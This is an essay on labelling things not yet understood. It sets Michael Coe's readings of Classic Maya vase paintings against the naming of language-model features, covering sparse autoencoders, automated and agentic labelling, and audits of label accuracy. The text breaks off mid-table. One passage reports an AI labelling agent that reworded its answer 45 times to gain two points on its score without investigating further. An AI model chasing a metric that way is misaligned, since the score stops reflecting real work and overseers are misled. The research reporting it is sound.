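# Checking labels on signs we cannot read: Maya iconography and AI interpretability

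## Maya pictures and neural features: what each is and what it means to label one

A label is a short description of what a sign, a painted figure or a part of a machine stands for. Scholars of Classic Maya art spent much of the twentieth century labelling signs and figures on pottery without being able to read the script painted next to them. Researchers in AI interpretability, who study what goes on inside trained neural networks, now do something similar with the internal parts of those networks. Both groups first collect the places where a thing turns up, then look for a description that fits.

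The comparison is only an analogy. It works best for how people arrive at a label and how they fool themselves in doing so. It works less well for what makes a label correct, because a Maya painter meant something by a sign, while nobody intended a network's features to mean anything.

### The vases, the script and a much later book

The Classic Maya lived in the lowland forests of southern Mexico and northern Central America between about AD 250 and 900. Their kings ruled from centres such as Tikal, Palenque and Copan and put up carved stone monuments there. *The History of the Study of Maya Vase Painting* (Miller 1989) follows the usual division of the period into an Early Classic from 250 to 550 and a Late Classic from 600 to 900.

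Maya painters also covered cylindrical vases, bowls and plates with enthroned lords, dancers, animals, gods and killings. A good vase has a scene, short captions beside the figures, and a band of signs around the rim. Most of these vessels come from graves. Looters dug up most of the ones that reached the art market from the 1960s on, so nobody knows exactly where they lay or what lay beside them. Miller notes that forgers have also made fake vases and restorers have repainted real ones.

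The Maya script was used from about 300 BC to AD 1700, according to *Through seeing stones* (Houston and Martin, 2016). In 2005, Stephen Houston told The Christian Science Monitor that 10,000 texts survive. The script mixes signs for whole words with signs for syllables. A scribe could spell *buhk*, "clothing", with the syllables *bu* and *ku*, and the reader dropped the last vowel. A scribe could also write a word sign and attach a phonetic complement, a syllable sign that gives part of the pronunciation. For example, a headless jaguar with the syllable *we* attached is *k'ew*, "pelt".

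The Popol Vuh is a narrative of the K'iche' Maya of highland Guatemala. The Penn Museum places it in a Maya literature written in European letters in the 16th and 17th centuries. Its best-known episode follows the Hero Twins, Hunahpu and Xbalanque, whose father and uncle were killed by the lords of Xibalba, the underworld. When the lords summon the Twins too, they survive a series of trials by trickery, defeat the lords and rise into the sky. The book is an obvious place to look for the story behind a strange painted scene, but it was written at least 800 years later than a vase painted around AD 700. It also comes from the highlands and is in a different Mayan language from the one the Classic scribes seem to have used.

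In 1973, scholars could read Maya dates easily but still found the rest of the writing hard, as Coe (1973) describes in *The Maya Scribe and His World*. Nineteenth-century scholars had worked out the reading order, the numbers (a dot is one, a bar is five) and from there the calendar. In 1958 Heinrich Berlin showed that each important centre had its own "emblem glyph". Two years later Tatiana Proskouriakoff sorted the dated monuments of Piedras Negras into series, none of them longer than a human lifetime, and concluded, without needing to pronounce any words, that each series recorded one ruler's reign. Yuri Knorosov, working in the Soviet Union, had argued that the script had signs for syllables, and by 1973 many specialists thought he was mostly right.

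Scholars made slower progress on pottery texts than on monument texts. J. Eric S. Thompson, the most influential scholar of the pottery texts, held that they were largely decoration by painters who could not read. Coe thought this quite wrong. He compared the rim texts of forty-eight vessels and found that the signs followed a fixed order, which he named the Primary Standard Sequence. He could not read the signs, so he gave them nicknames like Fish, Bat and Hand-Monkey, and warned that these were "merely mnemonic devices" with little or no bearing on meaning.

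This had changed by 1989, when Scientific American's *Maya Writing* credited the past decade with finally making the script readable, and Miller could report that rim texts named the vessel, its use for cacao and sometimes the scribe. The script was still not fully deciphered. In *Ten Phonetic Syllables* (1987), the epigrapher (a scholar of inscriptions) David Stuart described knowledge of the syllable signs as far from complete, with specialists disagreeing over several values. The list of known syllable signs still had gaps in 2016, when Zender, Beliaev and Davletshin added the *we* of the jaguar pelt in *The Syllabic Sign we and an Apologia for Delayed Decipherment*. Scholars had been mistaking this sign for others.

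### What a feature is

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then changes these lists layer by layer to produce an output. A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that is active on some inputs and not on others. Its activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to a given piece of input.

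One common hypothesis is that networks hold more features than they have numbers to store them in, by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. If so, researchers cannot find the features by examining the numbers one at a time. They therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activity as a few active features chosen from many. Training penalizes the SAE both for copying the activity inaccurately and for the total activation of its features.

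A toy case shows what the charge does. Let the model's activity on some token be just two numbers, $x = (3, 4)$, and let the SAE have three features, each with a direction of length one:

- A points along $(1, 0)$
- B points along $(0, 1)$
- C points along $(0.6, 0.8)$

The SAE can rebuild $x$ as $3A + 4B$, or as $5C$. Both copies are perfect. But training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(f_A + f_B + f_C)$$

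where $\hat{x}$ is the copy, each $f$ is an activation and $\lambda$ sets the price. The first description costs $7\lambda$ and the second $5\lambda$, so training favours C on its own. (In practice the charge also shrinks the 5 a little, at the cost of a slightly worse copy.) C is active, A and B are at zero, and somebody now has to say what C stands for.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. They trained three SAEs on one of its middle layers. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300, or less than one in 100,000, were active on an average token. The SAEs' copies of the model's activity were far from perfect, and the paper reports only that they captured at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never came on in a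 sample of ten million tokens. There is no comparable Maya sign list, in which most of the signs occur in no known text.

Researchers usually label a feature from its top-activating examples, the passages on which it responds most strongly. Templeton and colleagues named one feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because its top passages kept mentioning the bridge. A newer approach trains another model to describe the activity in prose, without a list of passages. This description is a plain-text readout, and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is one kind of system that produces it.

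Researchers can also change a feature's activation to see how the model's output changes. They can switch the feature off, which is called ablation, or turn it up, which is called steering. In the toy case, ablating C sends $(0, 0)$ to the next layer instead of $(3, 4)$, and steering C to 10 sends $(6, 8)$.

### Three things a label can claim

The most modest claim is that the same sign, figure, or feature recurs in particular places. Mayanists sensibly stopped there when they had to, as when they called one cigar-smoking old god God L because nobody knew his name. Labeling a feature only by its catalogue number, such as 34M/31164353, is equally modest.

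A stronger label gives a reading, which for a Maya sign is the word or syllable it spells. A feature has no pronunciation, so the nearest thing to a reading is the content its activation tracks. To label a feature this way is to claim that the named concept is present in the text whenever the feature is active.

The boldest kind of label is a claim about what a Maya sign meant to the people who used it, or what it was for. For a neural feature, the equivalent is a claim about what the feature does to the network's output.

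People move from one of these to the next without noticing, as a sign in the Primary Standard Sequence shows. Coe nicknamed it Wing-Quincunx, after a bird's wing and a pattern of five dots, with another sign in front. He correctly observed that it stood near the middle of the sequence, always before Fish, and that it was remarkably uniform across many centuries and thousands of square kilometres.

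Coe then tried to read it. The sign in front seemed to mark a place, judging from its use in the later Maya books. *Xik* is "wing" in most Mayan languages and *be* is "road". Together, *xi* and *be* suggested Xibalba, and Coe proposed that the whole meant "on the Road of Fright". He said that nobody could yet be definite, but each step looks reasonable on its own, and the reading fit his larger view that the sequence was a chant about the soul's descent to the underworld.

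Nearly all of Coe's interpretation was wrong. Zender, Beliaev and Davletshin list the sign in front as the syllable *yu*, not a place marker, and epigraphers now read the compound as *yuk'ib*, "his (or her) drinking vessel". Only the *b* sound remains from the word Coe read as "road". He was also wrong about how the compound was used, since it belongs to a text that tags the pot and its owner. But it does recur before Fish, as he observed.

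The claims made in labeling a feature can also be true or false separately. One feature that Templeton and colleagues label "transit infrastructure" responds to a passage about a bridge that train lines have to cross, which the writer calls a choke point. It also responds to one about the tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco, another choke point, and to one about the approaches to bridges and tunnels when people are trying to leave. A hurried reader who saw only these three might label the feature "traffic congestion" (a mistake invented for this example). But the feature also responds to a passage that doesn't mention traffic, about a plan to continue north across an aqueduct toward Wrexham, which failed when the money ran out. So the pattern is real, but "congestion" is the wrong reading. If a researcher turned the feature up and the model began to write about viaducts without mentioning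 congestion, the claim about how the model uses the feature would be false too, even though the feature would still respond to the same passages.

The aqueduct passage serves here as a held-out case, an example not used in making the label and kept back to test it. A passage about a jam in a town without a bridge resembles the label's subject, so it would be a hard negative if it did not activate the feature. Any score from such tests needs to be compared with a random baseline, the score the same method gets when the thing it studies is replaced with something random.

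Scholars can also read a word correctly but misunderstand its meaning or not know it. Zender (2017), in *Theory and Method in Maya Decipherment*, gives the examples of Etruscan and Meroitic, whose texts scholars can sound out with little understanding of what they mean. A milder case comes from Maya vases, where many of the strange creatures have captions containing the word *wahy* (spelled *way* in older work). Stephen Houston and David Stuart deciphered the word in 1989, and their decipherment still stands, but scholars have changed their view of what a *wahy* was. They first thought these beings were "co-essences" of Maya rulers, something like companion spirits. Zender, Beliaev and Davletshin report that more recent work stresses the beings' nocturnal and threatening side and connects the word with sorcery.

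### Where the two cases differ

Zender sets out five conditions for deciphering a script. Scholars must know what type of script it is, have enough texts, know the language, know something of the culture, and have a bilingual text or some similar constraint. Maya writing does well on all of them. About thirty Mayan languages survive, and their speakers include descendants of the people who used the script. An epigrapher who proposes a reading can look for the word in these languages. The flawed "alphabet" that the Franciscan Diego de Landa recorded in Yucatan in the sixteenth century serves as the bilingual text. The Penn Museum calls Landa's book the only approximation to a Rosetta Stone that Mayanists have.

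With a network, texts are easy to get, since anyone with access can feed it as many more as they like, but language is a problem. Although the input is ordinary English, Spanish or computer code, the numbers inside the network are not writing in any language people once spoke, and no one wrote them to communicate anything. This changes what makes a label correct. The scribe who wrote *yuk'ib* would have agreed or disagreed with an epigrapher's reading of it, but a feature's label can be judged only by how well it predicts when the feature comes on and what happens when someone interferes with it. Some features may have no short label that does this well.

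The list of features is also less certain than the list of Maya signs. Maya scribes drew their signs as separate shapes, so the signs were distinct even though scholars have confused some of them, such as *we* and *yu*. A list of features depends on the SAE that produced it. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

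Interpretability researchers have a great advantage over Mayanists because they can still run the network they study. A Mayanist with a doubtful reading has to wait for the next excavation, and cannot take a sign away from a Maya painter to see what the painter does without it. An interpretability researcher can change one activation, leave everything else alone, run the same sentence again and compare the outputs. Templeton and colleagues made such interventions part of their standard for a label. They asked that the concept reliably be present when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature change the model's behaviour in a relevant way.

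## Labels from a story: Maya vases read as a book of the dead

Coe's "Road of Fright" was one small part of a theory about every painted vase the Classic Maya made. In his 1973 catalogue, he concluded that the vases and their texts "deal exclusively with death and the Underworld". He thought the painters might have worked from a Maya Book of the Dead, like the Egyptian one. He could read very little of the writing. His evidence was the pictures, the belief that the pots came from graves, and the Popol Vuh.

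Coe knew the pots as well as anyone did. He gave his reasons and usually said when he was guessing, so it is fairly easy to see where his theory went beyond the evidence.

### From the grave to the Hero Twins

The argument has four steps:

1. Nearly all painted Maya vases come from tombs and graves.
2. So the Maya made them for funerals.
3. So the scenes on them take place in the underworld.
4. The Popol Vuh has the most famous account of the underworld, so the Hero Twins ought to be on the vases.

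Most of the vases that survive whole probably come from graves, but a vase is also more likely to survive in a sealed tomb than in a house, where someone eventually drops it. Suppose a town made 1,000 painted vases, buried 20 with the dead and used the rest at meals until they broke. Every intact vase dug up there would come from a grave, even though 98% of the town's vases had nothing to do with funerals.

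Wear would have been better evidence. Coe presumed that artists painted each vase just after the death of the person it was for. If so, the vases should have no marks of use. Miller reports that E. P. Dieseldorff, a German settler who dug at Chama in highland Guatemala in the 1890s, was struck that one Chama vase had not been used before its burial. This supports Coe, but it is only one vase. Thomas Gann, a British doctor who excavated in Belize, was already studying patterns of wear on Maya pots in 1918, so the method was available to Coe. In his entries, Coe describes erosion and root damage but pays little or no attention to wear from use.

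Coe relied mostly on evidence from other peoples to argue that scenes on funeral pots showed the underworld. The Tarascans of western Mexico killed a king's attendants at his funeral, including his cook, the woman who served his wine and his urinal bearer. The Aztecs did much the same, and Coe inferred that they expected the whole palace to carry on in the next world. A palace on a Maya vase might then be a dead man's palace. But Coe admitted that information on Maya death practices was scanty. People also bury their dead with objects that don't depict the afterlife, such as wedding rings, so finding a vase in a grave doesn't show that its scene is set in the underworld.

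Expecting the Hero Twins was a better move because the prediction could fail, provided Coe had a way to recognise the Twins that didn't depend on expecting them. The vases often show two nearly identical young men in rich dress, with marks on their bodies that Coe took as signs of gods. He called them the Young Lords and assumed that they were the Twins. A second pair wears headbands and black spots. He called these the Headband Gods and suggested that they were also the Twins, during their temporary death. A young man on his own could be one Twin without his brother. With all these options, Coe could probably have counted almost any handsome young man on a pot as a Twin.

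Some of his other matches are more specific and deserve more weight. On one vase, two dancers have armadillo heads, and in the Popol Vuh the Twins perform an Armadillo Dance before the lords of Xibalba. On another, a flying insect holds a cigar, and in the book the Twins fool the lords by putting fireflies on the tips of their cigars. Few stories include both an insect and a cigar. The bats are weaker evidence. The Popol Vuh has a House of Bats, but a painter in Guatemala could have painted bats without knowing the story.

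### Three vases, then every palace

Earlier writers had often taken the lords, traders and servants on the vases for living people. Coe answered them with three examples.

The Merchants Vase, from Chama, shows seven grotesque men, four of them with fans. Coe accepted that the men with fans were traders. Around the turn of the twentieth century, the German scholar Eduard Seler had argued from later Aztec and Mixtec art that the fans on a Chama vase, apparently this one, marked long-distance traders. Miller reports that scholars then took all fans in Maya art for signs of traders, and so misidentified many figures.

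But Coe thought these traders were gods. The two most important are painted in black, a colour of war and of the underworld. One wears a jaguar skin and has a beard and a bulbous nose, so Coe identified him as the black god of trade. The other is old, with a Roman nose and a cigar, so Coe identified him as God L. He inferred from these two that the other five men must be gods too, and that the whole scene must be in the underworld. He mentions nothing about the five themselves that identifies them as gods.

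The black paint can't settle the matter, since Coe himself said it could also mean war. God L can't quite settle it either. According to Miller, Coe took God L and another old god, God N, for the rulers of the underworld because they appeared so often on the vases. That reasoning holds only if the vases show the underworld, which the Merchants Vase was supposed to help prove. The argument isn't wholly circular, because Coe also had some outside evidence, such as the sinister owl-like bird on God L's headdress in a relief at Palenque.

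Coe's second example shows a trader riding in a litter with his retinue. Coe admitted that it would look like a scene from life without the spotted white dog stretching underneath. Dogs were a symbol of death, and in Mesoamerican belief a dog carried the dead across a river, so Coe concluded that the trader was on his last journey. But it is also fairly normal for travellers to have a dog with them, so this could still be a scene from life.

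The best of the three is a palace scene at Dumbarton Oaks, a research institute and museum in Washington. A lord in black paint sits on a throne among his underlings. The palace pilasters have the faces of a jaguar god whom scholars already connected with the underworld, and there is a skull off to one side. These two separate signs of death are decent evidence about this vase. But Coe notes elsewhere in the book that the same god's face often appears on the war shields that real Maya rulers hold on their monuments.

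Coe then wrote that "the same interpretation can be placed on all palace scenes". This is the biggest jump in the book, and three vases with a skull, a dog and some black paint are not enough evidence for it. He needed to look for a hard negative, in this case a palace scene with a king, servants and food but no sign of death. He had candidates, but he could always find a sign of death in them. On one vase, a young lord sits on a throne before two visitors, with a foaming drink and a dish of fruit. Coe pointed to the jaguar's head in a "death collar" on the jaguar-skin bundle beside the throne. In another throne scene, one of the visitors has black spots, so he thought the scene only looked like real life.

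Finding something was not difficult. Coe's signs of death and the underworld included skulls, crossed bones, loose eyeballs, black spots, black paint, jaguars, water-lilies, water birds, frogs, insects and cigars. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there were ten such signs and that each appeared on one in five ordinary court scenes, independently of the others. The chance that an ordinary scene would have at least one of them is

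$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

So Coe's method would label about nine in ten living kings as underworld figures. The 0.89 is not a reliable estimate, but Coe did not make the comparison he needed, which was to count how often the same signs surround kings on stone monuments.

He also noticed that the people in palace scenes wear highly standardised headdresses, which suggested to him that they were characters in a lost epic. *Hats and Titles*, a more recent study of the Late Classic court, proposes that certain headgear went with certain court titles, and that people with those titles appear often in court scenes. This would explain the standardisation at least as well, and it can be checked because the captions sometimes give the titles.

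### What Coe did with the misfits

Coe did see that some of his evidence fitted badly, and he reported it. The problem is what he did next.

Four major gods were absent or nearly absent from the vases: the sun god, the rain god, the Maize God and the supreme god Itzamna. Coe thought this was easy to explain, because they were gods of the earth's surface or the daytime sky and did not belong in the underworld. This was a reasonable claim in 1973, but also the riskiest in the book, because finding these gods on vases would count against his reading.

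The skeletal death god gave Coe the opposite problem. If the pots were only about death, the god should have appeared on them often, but Coe conceded that he was less common than one might expect. Coe suggested that the underworld had two regions and that the god ruled only one, the place of punishment. He based this on a Lacandon Maya belief that an "Elder Brother" decides which souls go to the torturer, though he thought the belief had probably absorbed some Christian ethics. Frequent appearances by the death god would also have supported the theory, so how often he appeared could not test it.

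Coe thought the Popol Vuh preserved only a fragment of a much longer epic. This may well be true, since most Maya literature is gone. But nobody can check what the lost parts contained, so he could count any scene that matched the Popol Vuh as support and assign any other scene to the missing text. He did sometimes turn down a match that he could have claimed. One vase shows a god who has just cut off a bound victim's head. The lords of Xibalba killed the Twins' father and uncle in much the same way, but Coe wrote that the scene did not seem to be their story.

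Coe was less careful with scenes of two enthroned rulers. He was sure that the two were the Hero Twins when they looked alike, but when they looked different, he inferred that the Maya sometimes had two kings at once and speculated that the Twins were the model for them. He was also flexible about dates, which he used as clues to the myths even when they missed the Venus dates by a day. The date on one vase falls a day before a standard date for Venus rising as the Evening Star, and the date on another falls a day after Venus rises as the Morning Star. Allowing a one-day miss in either direction triples the number of dates that count as a match.

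Coe's hardest case was a vase with a battle on it. Eleven men fight, and the captions name four of the victors and one of the losers. One victor is called "Captor of 2 Akbal". Coe conceded that the scene had few if any references to death rites and might commemorate a great event in one man's life. The vase looks like a counterexample to "exclusively", but two signs in the rim text persuaded Coe that the man was already dead and that the vase was therefore funerary. He had seen one of these signs on a vase whose text was about a death, but he said that its meaning was unknown. Even if the vase was funerary, that would not show that the battle took place in the underworld.

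### Which vases, and whose paint

The catalogue grew out of an exhibition at the Grolier Club in New York in the spring of 1971. The organisers chose objects from private and public collections for their beauty, their importance and the writing on them. After the exhibition closed, people showed Coe more vases, and he included some in the book because they added "highly important data substantiating my principal thesis". Because he selected these vases for supporting his thesis, they can't serve as held-out cases to test it, and he doesn't mention whether anyone showed him vases that failed to support it.

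Of the thirty-eight plates and vases he numbers 8 to 45, twenty belonged to unnamed collectors, nine to named ones, six to dealers and only three to museums. For most of them he gives a region of origin, such as "southern Campeche or northern Peten", often with a "probably" or "possibly". He does not cite an excavated tomb for any of them. So the premise that these vases came from graves was itself an inference, though probably a correct one.

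Better-documented vases did exist. *The Maya Vase Conservation Project* (Grant and Danien, 2006) describes 19 vases that Robert Burkitt excavated at Chama early in the twentieth century for what is now the Penn Museum. Seven of the eight Chama vases in Coe's catalogue came from anonymous collectors.

Without a recorded findspot, a scholar can have good reasons for assigning a vase to the wrong site, even when the picture on it survives. FutureLearn's *History of the Ancient Maya Buenavista Vase* imagines that looters had sold a vase that archaeologists actually dug up at Buenavista, in Belize. A reasonable scholar would then assign it to Naranjo, in Guatemala, because the style belongs to that region, the text mentions Naranjo and one of its lords, and looters hit Naranjo badly from the 1970s to the 1990s.

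Coe's guesses about where vases came from were sometimes good, though. He named one group, painted with fine dark lines on a cream background, "codex" style after the Maya's painted books. He thought these vases came from southern Campeche or the northern Peten. Velásquez lists El Mirador, Nakbe, Tintal and several other sites in the Peten where pieces with cream backgrounds have since been found.

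Some of the paint is also modern. According to Princeton University Art Museum's *Princeton Maya Vase Conservation Project*, early restorers glued broken vases together and filed down the joins, which removed some of the original painted lines. They then repainted the vases in acrylic. *Faking Ancient Mesoamerica* describes a more profitable practice, in which forgers paint a new scene on a plain ancient vase or on a painted one they have sanded down. Tremain (2018) argues in *Taking Ancient Maya Vases off their Pedestals* that scholars need to examine such vessels in conservation laboratories, because restoration and forgery have blurred the line between authentic and inauthentic.

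Kerr (1992), in *Notes on "The Acrylic Workshop"*, traced vases made by one group of forgers. They scraped or sandblasted ancient pots and repainted them, so a laboratory test of the clay would show that the pot was old. At first they copied well-known published vases. Later they combined parts of published scenes with their own inventions. One owner had ninety of these vases and believed that they were becoming the largest collection of Maya vases in the United States. Another vase entered the collection of Belize's Department of Archaeology after the authorities confiscated it, and a specialist journal published it as genuine. Kerr listed its faults, including glyphs that made no sense. A little acetone then dissolved the paint.

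Acetone doesn't work on forgeries fired in a kiln. For those, Kerr recommends a better knowledge of Maya images and writing alongside physical tests. The advice is sensible, but experts who judge a vase by whether its picture looks right are more likely to accept a fake that follows the accepted interpretation, which forgers can learn from the catalogues, and to reject a genuine vase that contradicts it. Restorers face a milder version of the problem, since anyone who fills a gap in a worn headdress has to decide what belongs there.

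None of this shows that someone repainted a vase to suit Coe, but one restorer, Robert Sonin, did help him interpret a vase he had restored. On this codex-style vase, a small rabbit sits in front of God L's throne, holding something in its paw. Sonin convinced Coe that the rabbit was painting a book. Nothing in Coe's account suggests that Sonin added the brush, and the reading may be right. But a reader of the catalogue cannot tell which lines in that part of the scene are original.

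### Painters who could not read

The writing on the vases was more reliable evidence than the pictures. Miller notes that restorers were least likely to retouch the glyphs, and that forgers were less likely to get them right. This helps explain why Coe's best result came from the rim texts.

Thompson thought the texts were mostly decoration because pottery painters combined signs in ways that never occur on monuments or in the surviving books, and made what he considered senseless mistakes in dates. Some of their favourite signs were also a monkey, a fish and a bird, which a person who couldn't read would recognise easily. Sylvanus Morley, another leading Mayanist, took much the same view, and according to Miller the two shaped a generation's thinking about the vases. The label discouraged people from checking it, because few scholars will spend years comparing signs they believe are ornament.

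Coe made an equally sweeping assumption, that decoration was an idea completely alien to American Indian cultures and that every element on a pot had a meaning unless someone proved otherwise. He had no way to know this, but it gave him a reason to go through the forty-eight rim texts that yielded the Primary Standard Sequence. Four different signs can be arranged in 24 orders, so a text that short would follow the sequence by chance only once in 24 times, and some of the texts had as many as twenty-two signs. In one small exception, the Bat sign came before one of its neighbours on one vessel and after it on another. Coe was sure of the relative position of only thirty-five signs.

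A fixed order rules out random ornament, but it does not quite rule out Thompson's view, because people who couldn't read might copy a pattern, leaving out signs to save space but keeping the rest in order. In 1952 the archaeologist John Longyear had already noticed that the rim texts of two vessels, one from Copan and one from Rio Hondo, were extremely alike. He concluded that one painter had copied the other, or that both had copied a third pot. But copying is a poor explanation for the end of the longer texts, because a painter following a pattern would have no reason to change only that part. Coe found that the signs there changed from pot to pot and seemed to refer to particular people and places, including a woman from Naranjo.

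The order of the signs was a real discovery, which Coe then explained using the Popol Vuh. He read the Bat sign as the killer bat of Xibalba and thought the Fish sign might be the Twins, who reappear as fish after their supposed death. These readings fitted his idea that the sequence was a chant for the dead, though he added that he could not prove it. He also reported that no rim text he knew had any firm relation to the scene below it. Coe took this as a sign that the text was a fixed chant, but it could also have suggested that the text was about something other than the underworld, and much of it was in fact about the pot.

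Thompson was also partly right. Hellmuth (2025) is still collecting examples of vases with pseudo-glyphs, signs that look like writing but aren't. Even Coe wrote of one vase that its painter had no interest in recording the Maya language. Thompson's mistake was to apply a label that fits some vases to nearly all of them, and Coe made the same mistake with his underworld label.

### How the reading spread

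Coe was not the first to use the Popol Vuh to explain a vase. Dieseldorff had used it in the 1890s, together with Landa's account of Yucatan, to interpret a vase from Chama. He saw a sacrifice with lords in attendance and took it for a scene of daily life, a quite different reading from Coe's, though he drew on the same book. In 1950 the archaeologist Frans Blom linked another vessel to the Hero Twins, and Miller says that other scholars ignored him completely. Thompson, who made little use of the Popol Vuh in his great book on the glyphs, thought that the vase from Rio Hondo illustrated a modern Kekchi Maya myth about the moon betraying the sun, and he repeated this for the rest of his life.

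Coe's interpretation became popular. Miller writes that Coe's catalogue revolutionised the study of Maya pots. It came out soon after specialists gave up the idea of peaceful calendar priests, and it gave them hundreds of strange figures to study. In 1978 Coe organised a second exhibition, *Lords of the Underworld*, at Princeton. A few years later Francis Robicsek and Donald Hales published *The Maya Book of the Dead*, a large study of codex-style pots.

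Coe's work drew objections from the start. Some archaeologists thought that nobody should study looted pots at all. Clemency Coggins asked whether legally excavated pots had the same rim text. Coe could answer that they did, because he had found it on a vase excavated at Uaxactun, and one of Longyear's two vessels came from a Harvard dig at Copan. George Kubler and several others raised an objection that was harder to answer, arguing that some of the scenes showed ordinary life.

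Coe's critics could also let a theory affect how they presented the evidence. R. E. W. Adams had excavated a fine vase at Altar de Sacrificios and read its texts as the names of real people at a funeral, possibly including a king of Yaxchilan. Many archaeologists defended this reading, and Miller thinks they did so partly because the vase was not looted. She reports that some of them moved the glyphs when they redrew the vase, which made the argument look better.

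By 1989 scholars had identified three of Coe's four missing gods on the vases: the rain god, the Maize God and Itzamna. By Coe's own reasoning, this was the one observation that should have counted against his reading of the vases. In *The Hero Twins*, Coe (1989) accepted that Itzamna was there and made him a third ruler of the underworld. He called this "less of a contradiction than it first appears", because the Aztecs had a similar creator god with a counterpart among the dead. In 1973 Coe had explained Itzamna's absence by saying he was a sky god, and now he explained his presence by saying a sky god could have an underworld side. Since Coe's reading could explain Itzamna's absence and presence equally well, neither supports it.

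Coe was much more willing to give up particular identifications. Karl Taube had shown that the Young Lords were not the Hero Twins but their father and uncle, and that the father was the Maize God. One of the gods Coe had considered missing was therefore among his favourite examples. Coe called Taube's solution brilliant and kept the Headband Gods as the Twins. He warned colleagues against drawing conclusions from only one or a few vessels. He still described the vases as funerary, and still attributed scenes with no counterpart in the Popol Vuh to a longer, lost epic.

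## Labels from examples: how language-model features get their names, and how often the names fail

Unlike Coe, who started with the story of the Hero Twins and looked for it on the vases, researchers who label features mostly start without a story in mind. They give a language model a feature's top-activating examples and have it find what these have in common. Starting without a story removes one source of error, but the labels still go wrong in several other ways, and researchers who have checked them by hand have found many bad ones.

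### From passages to a label

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023. They applied it to single neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, and gave the labelling model a list of tokens with the neuron's activation next to each one. Other researchers soon used it on SAE features. In July 2024 the open-source research group EleutherAI published a cheaper version, and its software library, Delphi, is now a standard tool. The steps are:

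1. Run the network over a large collection of text and record the feature's activation on every token.
2. Keep the passages with the highest activations, and mark the tokens on which the feature responded.
3. Show a language model the marked passages and ask for the common thread.
4. Store the answer, usually a phrase or a sentence, as the label.

In one of EleutherAI's sample sets, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so the label should be something like "idioms". EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Nobody will label that many features by hand, so most features have only the machine's label. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features, shows labels made this way.

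The second step causes a lot of the trouble. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who studied Delphi's labels for the SPAR research programme in late 2025, found that the top passages often look clean, while the weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. EleutherAI had already found that labels made from the top passages were narrow and did worse on weaker activations than labels made from passages drawn evenly from the whole range. Coe had a thesis to support when he added vases to his catalogue. A computer just ranks passages by strength, but the labelling model is still given only the tidiest cases.

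### Labellers that test their own guesses

A person who suspects that a feature responds to idioms can type in a new idiom and see whether the feature responds. Since 2025, several groups have built agents, programs in which a language model plans and runs such tests by itself.

In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a GPT-5 agent reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four labels for it. For each label, the agent writes a sentence that should activate the feature, runs it through the network and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or rewrites the label, or tests it again with a different sentence. If two unrelated labels survive, the agent reports both.

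Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-shot method on 120 features from three models, using GPT-5 for both. SAGE's gains were largest when a language model used the labels to write new text that should activate the feature. In the deepest layer they tested of GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate rose from 12% with Neuronpedia's labels to 67% with SAGE's. The gains were smaller when the labels were used to predict activations on existing text, and one of the twelve layers showed no gain. This difference makes sense, because SAGE also writes text to activate the feature while it is producing a label.

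*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that a revised label beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. We can't conclude from these percentages alone that revising helps, because the agent makes up to four revisions and a win for any of them counts. If the original and four revisions were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time.

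Their individual cases are more convincing. The one-shot label for one feature described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. After testing, all of the agent's revised labels mentioned informal French, which turned out to be the feature's main trigger. The first label described the topic of the passages but not their language.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that writes one description of what activates a feature and another of what the feature does to the output. On 100 features, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3% on a test that requires a label to cover passages that activate the feature and exclude near misses. DAFI can also work without a collection of passages, by putting each token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and checking which tokens activate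 the feature. This sometimes finds triggers that are missing from the stored passages.

But agents don't always do better. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent tools for testing guesses and steering the model, and it averaged 81.6% on 27 features, against 83.8% for Delphi's one-shot labels. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature, then reworded its answer 45 times to gain two percentage points without investigating further. They suspect the scoring was part of the problem, because it gave the agent little reward for finding out more.

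### Two audits, two meanings of failure

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) planned to train a model on Neuronpedia's labels, so they first checked whether the labels were good. They drew 200 features at random from an SAE in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, and read the top passages for each feature themselves.

They found no coherent pattern in the passages for 155 of the 200 features. They judged Neuronpedia's label accurate for 23 of the other 45 and inaccurate for 22. So only 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label.

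This is a bad result, but a few of the 155 features may have a good description that nobody could have found by reading the passages. Meng and colleagues looked for a pattern in the text that activates a feature. Some features make more sense as a push toward certain words in the output, and their top passages can look random. The other 45 are a small sample, so the true share of accurate labels among such features could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 66%.

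Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 features of an older and smaller SAE, with labels that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written using Delphi. A label had to cover most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two brief sentences, survive attempts to break it, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen labels, or 38%, failed at least one of these five criteria. Seven matched the activations poorly, seven missed that the feature was about the output, three were unclear or too long, and two were factually wrong.

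It is tempting to conclude that labels got worse between the two SAEs, or that Delphi's labels are better than Neuronpedia's. The audits can't support either conclusion, because almost everything about them differs:

| | Meng and colleagues | Parkhamchuk and Payne |
|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | Gemma 3 27B, layer 31 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 |
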